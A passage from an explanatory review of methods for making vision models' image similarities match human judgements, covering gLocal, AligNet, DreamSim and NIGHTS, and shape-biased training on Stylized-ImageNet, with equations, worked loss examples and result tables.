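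Peterson and colleagues also tested the weights on category learning rather than ratings. They used an algorithm to divide new photographs into two, three or four groups, and 2,880 people learned the groups by trial and error. People learned them more easily when the algorithm had used the weighted similarities, so the weights reflect something that also affects how people learn categories.

Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, objected that one weight per number is too restrictive. The individual numbers have no special meaning, since a rotated embedding would serve the classifier equally well. They replaced the list of weights with a full matrix W, so that every number in one embedding can combine with every number in the other:

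s(q, r) = z_qᵀ W z_r

Their data were 112,784 comparisons of bird photographs, each recording which of two birds a person found more similar to a third. The unweighted embedding predicted 67.8 per cent of the choices, Peterson and colleagues' method 78.0 per cent and the full matrix 90.3 per cent. These figures are for new comparisons of photographs that were also used in training. Accuracy fell when the photographs were new as well.

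The best version of W also allowed the similarity of A to B to differ from the similarity of B to A. Attarian and colleagues give an example: a person can find North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea, because they think of a different feature in each case. Distance can't represent this difference because it is the same in both directions. The later methods nevertheless used symmetric similarities again.

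### Keeping close neighbours in place

These studies tested only whether a transformed embedding predicted human judgements. In their 2022 comparison of models, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a matrix to the odd-one-out choices in THINGS and found that it also improved agreement with human judgements in two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. They did not establish how the transform affected the rest of the embedding.

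The answer, in the 2023 paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues, was that it could do a lot of damage. They call the simplest version the naive transform. It multiplies each embedding by a matrix W and adds a constant list b, choosing both to minimise

L_odd + λ‖W‖²

L_odd is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the transformed embeddings give to the human choice. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Suppose one direction in the embedding separates animals from vehicles and another separates spaniels from terriers. THINGS has one image per object and random triplets, so most choices depend on broad categories. Shrinking the direction for breeds therefore lowers the penalty and barely raises L_odd, but it makes the embeddings of spaniels and terriers overlap.

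Changing the penalty prevents most of this:

L_odd + λ‖W − cI‖²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves an embedding unchanged, and c is the average of the entries on W's diagonal. The penalty is now zero when W only rescales the embedding. Any other change is penalised, so training favours it only if it improves predictions of human choices enough to outweigh the penalty. The full method, called gLocal, adds a term that compares each ImageNet image's similarities to all the others before and after the transform, and penalises changes among close neighbours. The table shows the effect on a large version of CLIP.

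| Measure (per cent) | Original | Naive transform | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices on THINGS | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbour | 100 | 12.2 | 76.3 |
| Accuracy after five examples per class | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |
| Detection of images from outside a class | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The two transforms agree with people equally often, but the naive one lowers accuracy in learning from five examples by 20 points. Agreement with people on the odd-one-out task is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is still useful. The naive transform does improve the detection of outsiders, where fine distinctions may matter less.

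Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted gLocal to deliberately wrong answers, in which the odd one out was never the image the person had chosen. This either changed nothing or made the model clearly worse at other tasks, so the gain seems to come from the content of the judgements.

The gains were largest on broad categories. On Entity-13, a test with 13 very general classes, the same version of CLIP improved from 65.3 to 71.9 per cent, but on the 100 narrower classes of CIFAR-100 it improved by less than a point. Networks trained only on ImageNet gained little outside the broad categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use to organise objects. A linear transform, like a retrained last layer, can only use what the embedding already contains.

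### AligNet

To go further, engineers have to change the network itself, but THINGS is too small for that because its millions of judgements cover only 1,854 images. According to Lampinen and Greff, large models fine-tuned on it directly overfit at once and lose many of their earlier skills. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2025 paper, compares direct fine-tuning with the indirect method. Direct fine-tuning nearly always left the model less accurate on ImageNet, given one example per class, than the original model. It also produced less agreement with people on THINGS than the indirect method did.

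The indirect method, AligNet, uses the human judgements to adjust one model, the teacher, and then uses the teacher's answers to train others, the students. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model trained on images with captions. Its own weights stay fixed, and the only new part is a transform of its embedding x:

x′ = Wx + b

Each response in THINGS is a single choice, which does not show how divided people would be over the same triplet. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used a statistical model called VICE to estimate, from the whole collection, how likely people are to give each of the three possible answers. These probabilities are soft labels. The transform minimises

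(1/n) Σ_s Σ_k p_sk ln(p_sk / q_sk) + λ‖W − cI‖²

where s runs over the n triplets and k over the three pairs in each one, p is the estimated human probability that a pair is the most similar, and q is the teacher's. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. The last term is the penalty from the 2023 paper. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent.

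The teacher then processed the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, and a standard clustering algorithm sorted the transformed embeddings into 500 clusters. Each new triplet contains two images from one cluster and one from another. Three images drawn at random are usually unrelated, and students trained on such triplets did consistently worse when learning from one example. Drawing two images from one ImageNet class worked as well as using clusters, but it requires labels.

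The teacher labelled 10 million of these triplets with its own probabilities. No person judged any of them, so the students learn from the teacher's imitation of human judgement, including its errors.

In the last step, all of a student's weights can change. The student minimises

(1/B) Σ_s Σ_k p_sk ln(p_sk / q_sk) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²

Now p comes from the teacher and q from the student. B is the number of triplets in a batch, θ* denotes the student's original weights, and θ denotes its current weights. The penalty keeps θ close to θ* so that the student does not lose what it learned before.

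Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The divergence is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.243 + 0 − 0.110 ≈ 0.13

A hard label would record only that the first pair is the most similar, and the loss would be the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that pair. The two kinds of label rank the same students differently:

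| Student's probabilities | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The most confident student has the lowest loss on the hard label but the highest on the soft label, because it gives the answer a higher probability than the teacher does. Training on soft labels therefore teaches a model which comparisons are difficult as well as which answer is most common.

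### Agreement at three levels of abstraction

THINGS mostly tests broad categories, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgements called Levels. It contains the answers of 473 people to three kinds of triplet made from ImageNet images. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, and fine triplets show three images from the same category. Class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches their most common answer.

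The table gives the lowest and highest scores among seven students before and after fine-tuning. The students differ in size and original training, which included classification, captioning and learning from unlabelled images. The ceiling is the average agreement between one person and the majority of the other four.

| Triplets | Before (per cent) | After (per cent) | Human ceiling (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
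| Coarse | 35.5–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 40.8–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Class-boundary | 70.4–93.7 | 93.1–94.2 | 89.2 |

As the view predicts, the original models were good at class boundaries and poor at broad categories, but they were also poor at fine distinctions, which the view does not obviously predict. Fine-tuning helped most on the coarse triplets. *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, reports a relative improvement of up to 93.5 per cent. That figure refers to the largest ImageNet classifier's rise from 35.5 to 68.6 per cent, and it is so high partly because the model started barely above chance.

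The students improved less on fine triplets, and one of them, DINOv1, did not improve at all. Any gain is a little surprising, because the human judgements used to align the teacher contain almost no comparisons within a category. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the students combine people's broad groupings with the finer structure of the teacher's own embedding.

For similarity ratings within a single category, AligNet improved the models' agreement with people on animals and cars, but on fruit, furniture and vegetables it did not clearly differ from the other versions of the models. Muttenthaler and colleagues think this is because animals and cars are more common in THINGS. AligNet also had very little effect on how well the models judged distorted copies of small image patches. All the changes were below two points, and DINOv1 became slightly worse at one of the two kinds of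 comparison.

### Scores above the human ceiling

On coarse triplets, every fine-tuned student scored above the ceiling. The models and the people took slightly different tests, so this does not mean that the models judge similarity better than people do.

Suppose three of five people choose the starfish as the odd one out, one chooses the fox and one the cat. A model that chooses the starfish scores 100 per cent for the triplet. The human score is 60 per cent, because only the three people who chose the starfish agree with the most common choice among the others.

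The target on Levels is the majority answer, which individuals often don't choose. A score above the ceiling means the model predicts the group's answer better than a typical member of the group does. Models can do this without special training, since four of the seven students scored above the ceiling on class-boundary triplets before any fine-tuning.

On THINGS, where each answer comes from one person, the fine-tuned students scored between 59.4 and 62.5 per cent, below the ceiling of about two thirds.

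### Uncertainty and response times

People's median response time was 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.1 for fine ones and 3.3 for coarse ones. If the students have learned which comparisons people find hard, they should be less certain about the triplets that took people longer.

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, −Σ p ln p. The entropy is about 0.11 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), 0.90 for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and 1.10 when all three are equal. On coarse triplets, the rank correlation between entropy and response time ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 for the original models, and from 0.48 to 0.51 after fine-tuning.

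This is some of the better evidence for AligNet, since the training did not use response times. For comparison, disagreement among the five people who saw a coarse triplet correlated at only 0.33 with their response times, although five answers give only a rough measure of disagreement.

### Comparison with Gemini

Vision-language models learn from a lot of text, which might teach them how people group things without training on similarity judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the Levels triplets to two versions of Google's Gemini, with a prompt close to the instructions given to people.

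| Model | Coarse (per cent) | Fine (per cent) | Class-boundary (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AligNet students | 65.7–68.6 | 58.9–62.9 | 93.1–94.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0 | 58.8 | 89.2 |

The 2025 paper concludes that both Gemini versions do substantially worse than the AligNet students. This is true for coarse and class-boundary triplets, but on fine triplets Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than five of the seven students. On coarse triplets, it scored 6 points higher than the older and smaller Flash model. Google has since replaced both models, so these results do not show how current ones compare.

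### Effects on other tasks

Practical usefulness matters to the argument because, without it, agreement with people is valuable only to someone who already accepts people's concepts as the target. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models in three ways, each time fitting a simple classifier to the embeddings.

In the hardest test, the classifier saw one labelled example per class. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. All the student models improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which use different subtypes of each class for training and testing. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, which contains ordinary photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

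The results were weaker when the images themselves were altered. SigLIP became slightly worse on blurred or noisy images and on drawings and sculptures. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, fine-tuning had a negligible or harmful effect on altered and unusual versions of ImageNet. SigLIP2 still usually improved on BREEDS and when learning from few examples. The benefit may therefore shrink as the original models get better.

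### How much comes from the human judgements

An AligNet student learns how people group objects, but it also learns from a strong teacher, and copying any strong teacher might have improved it. To separate these effects, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students on answers from the same teacher without the transform fitted to human judgements. They also tested leaving out the teacher and fitting a linear transform to human judgements for each student. The table gives the results for coarse triplets in Levels.

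| Student | Original (per cent) | Teacher without human data (per cent) | Linear transform only (per cent) | AligNet (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (ImageNet classifier) | 36.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 57.4 | 49.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP (images and captions) | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 |

Copying the unadjusted teacher accounts for 20 of the 32 points the ImageNet classifier gained. DINOv2 agreed less with people after copying that teacher, so its improvement depends on the human data. For SigLIP, the simple linear transform worked almost as well as the whole procedure, presumably because its embedding already contained the broad categories and they needed only more weight.

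Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute most of the practical gain to the teacher and the training method rather than the human judgements. In the tests with one example per class, students of the unadjusted teacher did nearly as well as the AligNet students. The human data added a small but consistent improvement.

They think the human data matter more on BREEDS, where some students did better than the teacher on one benchmark. That is plausible, but BREEDS takes its broad classes from WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English word meanings, so a model that groups objects as people do has an advantage. The same applies to Entity-13, a BREEDS benchmark on which gLocal made one of its largest gains. There is good evidence that human judgements help with tasks that depend on human concepts, but much weaker evidence that they help with other tasks.

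In a final experiment to see what the human data had changed, Muttenthaler and colleagues found the 200 pairs of images on which an AligNet student and a student of the unadjusted teacher disagreed most. Both images in a pair came from the same ImageNet category, such as two red pandas in different styles of picture. Forty-nine people rated how similar the contents were. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet student's similarities and at −0.12 with the other student's, which seemed to depend more on colour and style. But the researchers had told people to ignore superficial visual features, so the result shows only that AligNet made the student better at judging similarity of content, and someone searching for pictures in a matching style might prefer the other student.

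### What the target leaves out

Muttenthaler and colleagues name several limits of their approach. Their models give two images the same similarity in every context, although people's judgements change with context. Judgements also differ between people, and may differ systematically between cultures. The participants in Levels were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50, recruited online, and the objects in THINGS all have English names. A soft label records that people are divided over a triplet, but not who gave which answer. If one group always chose the fox and another always chose the cat, the student would learn to be unsure between them, even though there might be no person who was unsure.

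Finally, they caution that human judgement contains mistakes and contradictions, so perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable. They suggest that future work should find ways to learn from human knowledge without copying human imperfections. Odd-one-out data alone do not distinguish knowledge from imperfections. Shown a dolphin, a shark and a dog, many people might pick the dog as the odd one out because the other two live in the sea, while a zoologist might pick the shark because the other two are mammals. If most answers name the dog, the student learns to name the dog, and the training data do not indicate whether this is a mistake or a reasonable way to group animals.

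## The view that a model should judge visual resemblance as people do: fine-tuning on appearance

Some researchers would train models only on judgements of how pictures look, such as whether they match in layout, pose, colour or number of objects. A person can see that two photographs show a dolphin in the same pose without the zoology needed to decide whether a dolphin belongs with a shark or with a dog. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) set out to collect judgements that are automatic, stable over time and shared by everyone. They call these "cognitively impenetrable", a psychologists' term for perception unaffected by a person's beliefs and reasoning.

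Using visual resemblance as the target avoids two difficulties with copying people's concepts. Learning more about animals should not change how alike two pictures of them look, and if everyone judges the resemblance the same way, nobody has to decide whose judgement to copy. On this view, a model is wrong to treat two pictures as nearly identical because both show a cat, when one cat is asleep in a corner and the other is leaping across the frame.

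### From LPIPS to DreamSim

Engineers need a measure of how different two pictures look, for example to check whether a compressed photograph still resembles the original. Older measures apply a fixed formula to pixels or small patches. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) reported that the internal activations of neural networks predicted human judgements far better, even though nobody had trained the networks for this purpose.

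The resulting metric is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It runs both images through a network and, as *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains, multiplies the activations in several layers by learned weights. It then measures the difference at each position, averages over the positions and adds up the layers. The weights are learned from BAPPS, a set of 187,700 comparisons of distorted patches 64 pixels square. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) report 83 per cent human consistency on this task, so people disagree on a fair number of the comparisons.

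LPIPS compares images patch by patch. Fu and colleagues wanted a metric that would also register changes in pose or layout, so they built DreamSim, which uses embeddings of whole images and a new set of judgements called NIGHTS.

### The NIGHTS judgements

Fu and colleagues made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using prompts of the form "An image of a [category]". Each triplet contains a reference image and two variations from the same prompt, so all three show the same kind of thing. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the variation that was more similar to the reference. In some trials, one of the two candidates was the reference itself. About 20 per cent of participants got at least one of these trials wrong, and the researchers discarded all their answers.

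The dataset began with 100,000 image triplets. Votes were collected in ten rounds, and a triplet was dropped as soon as a valid vote differed from the earlier ones. The final set has 20,019 triplets, each with six to ten unanimous votes.

In a second experiment, meant to check these answers, people saw images for half a second each, with others in between, and said whether two of them were identical. Models that agreed more often with people's choices in NIGHTS also agreed more often with people in this experiment. The choices therefore don't depend entirely on how the question was asked, although the images in this check came from triplets that had already passed the filter.

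### Training on the judgements

The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If d_chosen is the distance from the reference to the image people chose, and d_other is the distance to the other image, the loss for one triplet is

L = max(0, m − (d_other − d_chosen))

This is a hinge loss with margin m, which Fu and colleagues set to 0.05. Suppose the distances are 0.30 and 0.32, and people choose the first image as more similar. The model also gives the first image the smaller distance, but the gap of 0.02 is less than the margin, so the loss is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03.

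| Distance to chosen image | Distance to other image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Once the gap reaches 0.05, the triplet no longer affects the model. Unlike AligNet's soft labels, the hinge loss does not penalise overconfidence, and it treats every triplet as equally clear.

With so few triplets and such large models, Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction to it. Apart from a scaling factor, the new matrix is

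W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries. With a rank of 16, B is 768 by 16 and A is 16 by 768, so the correction has only 24,576 numbers to adjust. Fu and colleagues trained about 0.67 per cent of each model's parameters in this way, and got better agreement with people than when they fine-tuned all of them.

DreamSim joins the embeddings of CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINO, which learned from images without labels. LPIPS agreed with people on 70.7 per cent of the NIGHTS triplets held back from training. The three models together agreed with people on 90.8 per cent before fine-tuning, and DreamSim, the fine-tuned version, on 96.2 per cent. Most of the improvement over LPIPS therefore came from using newer models, and fine-tuning on human judgements added about 5 points.

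Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, extended the method to parts of an image. They tuned mainly vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and produce an embedding for each patch and one for the whole image. Finding an object's outline requires the patch embeddings, but NIGHTS contains only judgements of whole images. Sundaram and colleagues therefore averaged the patch embeddings, appended the average to the whole-image embedding and applied the same hinge loss to the combined embedding, so that training on whole-image judgements also adjusts the patch embeddings.

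### Effects on other tasks

Sundaram and colleagues compared each model tuned on NIGHTS with its original version on several tasks, to find out whether tuning made the models more useful in general or only better at predicting similarity.

| Task | Results that improved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling each pixel by object (segmentation) | 16 of 20 | DINO on ADE20k, pixels correct: 54.8 to 60.2 per cent |
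| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 | DINO on SUN-RGBD, error: 4.90 to 4.79 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 | CLIP on Clevr-Count, average error: 1.09 to 0.81 |
| Finding the same garment in a shop's photographs | 18 of 18 | Three models joined, first match correct: 13.5 to 23.4 per cent |
| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 | OpenCLIP on pet breeds, accuracy: 90.4 to 83.7 per cent |

These counts make the evidence look broader than it is, because several of the results are different measures of the same predictions. The depth figures, for example, come from two models on three tests with six measures each. The benefit also depended on the model. Across segmentation and depth, DINO improved on 27 of 28 measures, but its successor DINOv2 improved on only 16 of 28. Sundaram and colleagues point out that the makers of DINOv2 had used some of these datasets to select its training images, which might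 explain part of the difference.

The tuned models were also better at choosing examples for a vision-language model. OpenFlamingo and a second vision-language model, both now old, classified a new picture more accurately when the tuned models picked three similar labelled pictures to add to the prompt. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) covers a less closely related use, working out from brain recordings what a person was looking at.

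The counting result is the most surprising, since nobody in the NIGHTS study was asked to count. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that people noticed the number of objects anyway, because it varies in many of the triplets. Their method estimates the count in a new image from the most similar images in a labelled set, so it works better if the model treats images with the same number of objects as similar.

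This gain looks narrower in a different test on Clevr-Count. When Sundaram and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to predict the number of objects, fine-tuning lowered its accuracy for five of the six models. They consider this test a poor fit for counting, because when the correct answer is eight, it treats seven as no better than two. The objection is fair, but the tests also differ in how they use the embedding. A nearest-neighbour method uses the existing distances between embeddings, whereas a trained classifier can give more weight to the features that indicate number. Fine-tuning may have made number more prominent in the embedding without adding any information about it.

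### Low-level, mid-level and conceptual judgements

Any extra training might have helped, so Sundaram and colleagues repeated it with other data. They used 13,900 triplets from each of four sources and kept the training settings the same:

- NIGHTS, whose pictures differ in pose, layout, colour and number, which they call mid-level similarity
- BAPPS, whose patches differ in low-level distortions such as blur
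- THINGS, whose odd-one-out choices mostly concern what kind of object a picture shows
- ImageNet, with two images from one class and a third from another, and no human judgement of similarity

NIGHTS gave the largest improvements in counting and garment retrieval. BAPPS and ImageNet made little difference, and THINGS made the models worse overall. NIGHTS was also the best of the four for segmentation and depth. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that mid-level judgements are the most useful because many vision tasks depend on the properties that vary in NIGHTS.

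This explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in more than the kind of judgement. Each NIGHTS label comes from the judgements of at least six people. A THINGS label is one person's choice, which is often not the most common one, and the hinge loss gives unusual answers the same weight as popular ones. THINGS also reuses the same 1,854 images, while each NIGHTS triplet has three new ones. A fairer test would use only those THINGS triplets on which many people agree, or add wrong answers to NIGHTS until its labels were equally noisy. The experiment does show that NIGHTS is the best of these four datasets for such tasks when the training method is the same.

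Fu and colleagues found that tuning on NIGHTS increased most models' agreement with people on BAPPS and reduced it on THINGS. They suggest that people making automatic judgements attend more to appearance than to category. NIGHTS cannot support this, because all three pictures in a triplet come from the same category, so people could not choose by category.

### Keeping only unanimous triplets

The case for this target depends on people agreeing about appearance, and in NIGHTS they agree because the researchers removed the triplets they disagreed on. After two votes, 74,346 of the 100,000 triplets were still unanimous, and after ten rounds only a fifth of the original set remained. Careless clicks must explain a few of the removals, but probably not most of them.

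A triplet can also pass the filter when some people would disagree. If 80 per cent of all people would choose the first image, there is about a 21 per cent chance (0.8⁷) that seven people picked at random will all choose it. People probably disagree about some of the remaining triplets, and the dataset no longer shows which.

Leaving out disputed triplets is reasonable if the metric is meant to capture only differences that everybody sees. But it means that DreamSim's score of 96.2 per cent covers only the clearest comparisons. The training data also lack ambiguous comparisons, so they cannot teach a model when people would be unsure, whereas AligNet's soft labels can.

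People may also disagree because they are comparing different things. One picture may match the reference in pose and the other in colour, and asking which is "more similar" leaves open which matters. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to pick the odd one out in a named respect, such as "cat pose" or "lighting". They collected about a million votes on 24,342 triplets, with five people judging each. Where people disagreed, the researchers kept the split as a soft label, and they dropped a question only if three or more people answered "can't tell".

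People often disagree about appearance even when they know what to compare. Wang and colleagues put human consensus at 67.5 per cent, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. Their figure is the probability that two votes drawn from the same question match, but the calculation can draw the same person's vote twice. There were just under five votes per question, so excluding those repeats lowers agreement between different people to about 59 per cent. The researchers deliberately made the triplets difficult, so this figure is not typical of everyday pictures.

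DreamSim matched a randomly chosen person's vote 50.5 per cent of the time and LPIPS 46.2 per cent. Both give the same answer whichever aspect of similarity the question names, so they were unlikely to do well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can read the question, reached 58.4 per cent, and a model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on their data came within 2.8 points of their consensus figure. The fine-tuned model still could not fully separate one aspect from another. When asked to compare only the number of objects, it rated pairs of ducks as more similar to each other than to pairs of other things.

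### Why classification gets worse

The losses on natural images are probably not noise. Accuracy fell in 35 of 42 combinations of model and dataset, and five of the seven gains were on a single dataset of house numbers. All six models became worse at recognising flowers, pet breeds, textures and scenes. AligNet, by contrast, usually improved accuracy with one labelled example per class. The two studies differ in almost every respect besides the kind of judgement used, so their results do not establish that conceptual judgements help classification and appearance judgements harm it.

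| | Sundaram and colleagues | AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images in a triplet | Three generated pictures of one category | Two photographs from one cluster, one from another |
| Labels | Unanimous human choices | A teacher's probabilities |
| Loss | Hinge loss with a margin | KL divergence |
| Limit on changes to the model | Low-rank adaptation | Penalty for moving away from the original weights |
| Labelled images for the classifier | Each dataset's training set | One per class |

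The most direct explanation for the drop in accuracy is the training data. Suppose a triplet shows three Siamese cats and people choose the one in the same pose as the reference. The hinge loss moves the other cat away from the reference, although a breed classifier needs all three close together. Sundaram and colleagues similarly suggest that the tuning makes it harder to separate categories that look alike. Unfamiliar subjects don't explain the drop, because the NIGHTS prompts used categories from the same flower and scene datasets on which accuracy fell.

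Sundaram and colleagues tested part of this explanation by training DINO on each of the four kinds of triplet and measuring classification on some of the datasets. The original model did best on every dataset except one that tests recognition of an object's pose, where training on NIGHTS helped. Training on BAPPS or ImageNet triplets often harmed classification less than training on NIGHTS, so the choice of data matters. But THINGS did not improve classification, and neither did the ImageNet triplets, which reward keeping classes apart. Changing the data alone was therefore not enough to reproduce AligNet's gains.

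Sundaram and colleagues also considered whether generated images caused the loss of accuracy. SynCLR, one of the six models, had already learned from generated images, yet it still lost accuracy on six of the seven natural-image datasets. Overtraining is another possible cause. On garment retrieval, the benefit of fine-tuning on NIGHTS shrank after about 1,000 training steps, but they did not report the same test for classification.

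Nobody in either study trained a model on NIGHTS with AligNet's soft labels and penalty, so the loss and the limit on changes remain untested as explanations. Muttenthaler and colleagues' work gives indirect evidence that they matter, since conceptual judgements also harmed classification when applied without the right safeguards. AligNet's practical gain came mostly from its teacher and training method, so it is weak evidence about conceptual judgements themselves.

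The number of labelled images could matter as much as any of these explanations. A classifier trained on one image per class depends heavily on the distances already in the embedding. With a full training set, it can learn which directions are useful, so it gains little from rearranged distances but still loses accuracy if fine-tuning has blurred a distinction it needs. Separating this explanation from the others would require running both kinds of model on both tests.

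Some conflict between classifying images and judging their resemblance may be unavoidable. A model should ignore pose and lighting when it names a breed, but these affect whether two pictures look alike. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports a trade-off in models with no training on human judgements. Larger size, longer training and stronger data augmentation, which usually improve classification, reduced the models' agreement with people about distorted images.

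### Starting from human judgements

Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether a different method could keep the benefits and avoid the losses. In *Beginning with You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the order of training. They first trained the image encoder of a CLIP model on NIGHTS, starting from random weights, and then trained the whole model in the usual way on 15 million captioned images. The first stage took about 3 GPU-hours and the second about 3,800.

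Compared with a model that skipped the first stage, this one was more accurate on 23 of 29 classification datasets, without any training on them. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 18.9 per cent, compared with 15.1 per cent for the other model. Accuracy was 8.0 points higher on flowers and 5.6 points higher on pet breeds, although these were among the datasets on which the models tuned by Sundaram and colleagues had lost accuracy.

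Hu and colleagues applied the same judgements afterwards, fine-tuning the ordinary model on NIGHTS. Its agreement with people reached 91 per cent, but its success at finding the right caption for a photograph fell from 14.2 to 1.3 per cent, because the fine-tuning had moved the image embeddings away from the text embeddings they have to match. The image embeddings may still have been useful, however. Sundaram and colleagues avoided the mismatch by fitting new classifiers to the embeddings.

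The gains from starting with NIGHTS need more support. Both models are weak by current standards, and Hu and colleagues say that random starting weights can shift ImageNet accuracy by several points. They compare only one model of each kind, so chance could account for a good part of the 3.8 points. They also did not try a first stage with the same pictures and shuffled answers, which would show whether the human choices matter or whether any early training on images would help as much. They do not report how closely the finished model agrees with people on NIGHTS. After training on 15 million captions, it may classify better but keep little of its earlier agreement with human judgements of resemblance.

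## The view that a model should use the cues people use

Judgements of similarity record what people conclude about pictures, but not which parts or properties of the pictures they based those conclusions on. A model can reproduce the judgements and still depend on something people ignore. Some researchers therefore choose a target that requires a model to reach the right answer from the cues people use.

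People who hold this view argue mainly that a model that uses the wrong cue to reach the right answer will fail later, when the cue no longer predicts the answer. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recounts the case of a model meant to decide which pneumonia patients most needed care. It had learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but those patients had received better care. The model fitted the records, but using it to decide who needed care would have been dangerous.

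Reweighting also removes bad cues, but the only test of a cue is whether using it gives the right labels. On this view, the cues people use are the standard, which requires the further assumption that those cues will keep working. Geirhos and colleagues argue for shape on the grounds that noise, rain and snow easily disturb an object's texture, while its shape stays fairly stable.

### Training on repainted images

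Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learned to use texture from ImageNet because texture is often enough to get the label right. To make texture useless for predicting the label, they built Stylized-ImageNet by using a style-transfer program to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur, for example, kept its outline and its label, but the painting's texture replaced that of its fur.

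As a check, they trained a network that could combine evidence only from patches 9 pixels across. It put the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10.0 per cent of the repainted ones. A full ResNet-50 reached 79.0 per cent on the repainted images, so they still contained enough information for a network that could use larger structures.

Training on the repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the texture-shape hybrids from 22 to 81 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for people. The table shows the results on ordinary photographs. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds and labels objects.

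| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (per cent) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7 | 75.1 |

The network in the second row, which has a shape bias of 81 per cent, lost 16 points of accuracy. The gain of 0.6 points in the last row belongs to a different network, which finished its training on ordinary photographs. That network also trained for much longer than the first, so the gain may be unrelated to shape. The improvement in detection is larger and appears in both networks trained on the two kinds of image.

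The network trained only on repainted images was also more robust to noise, altered contrast and nearly every other distortion, though not to blur. It had been trained on none of these distortions. On a benchmark of 15 common corruptions, training on both kinds of image lowered the error score from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attributed these improvements to the use of shape. These are historical results for a 2015 architecture, but much of the later argument about shape starts from them.

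### Shape bias without robustness

Repainting makes texture uninformative, but it also shows the network far more varied images. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects with edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines extracted from photographs. Edge maps keep shape and remove texture without adding variety of style.

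They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, and most of the networks finished training on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All reached about 87 per cent accuracy on clean images. The middle columns show how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture of 100 hybrid images, along with the shape bias calculated from those counts.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (per cent) | Accuracy on corrupted images (per cent) |
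|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Repainted | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
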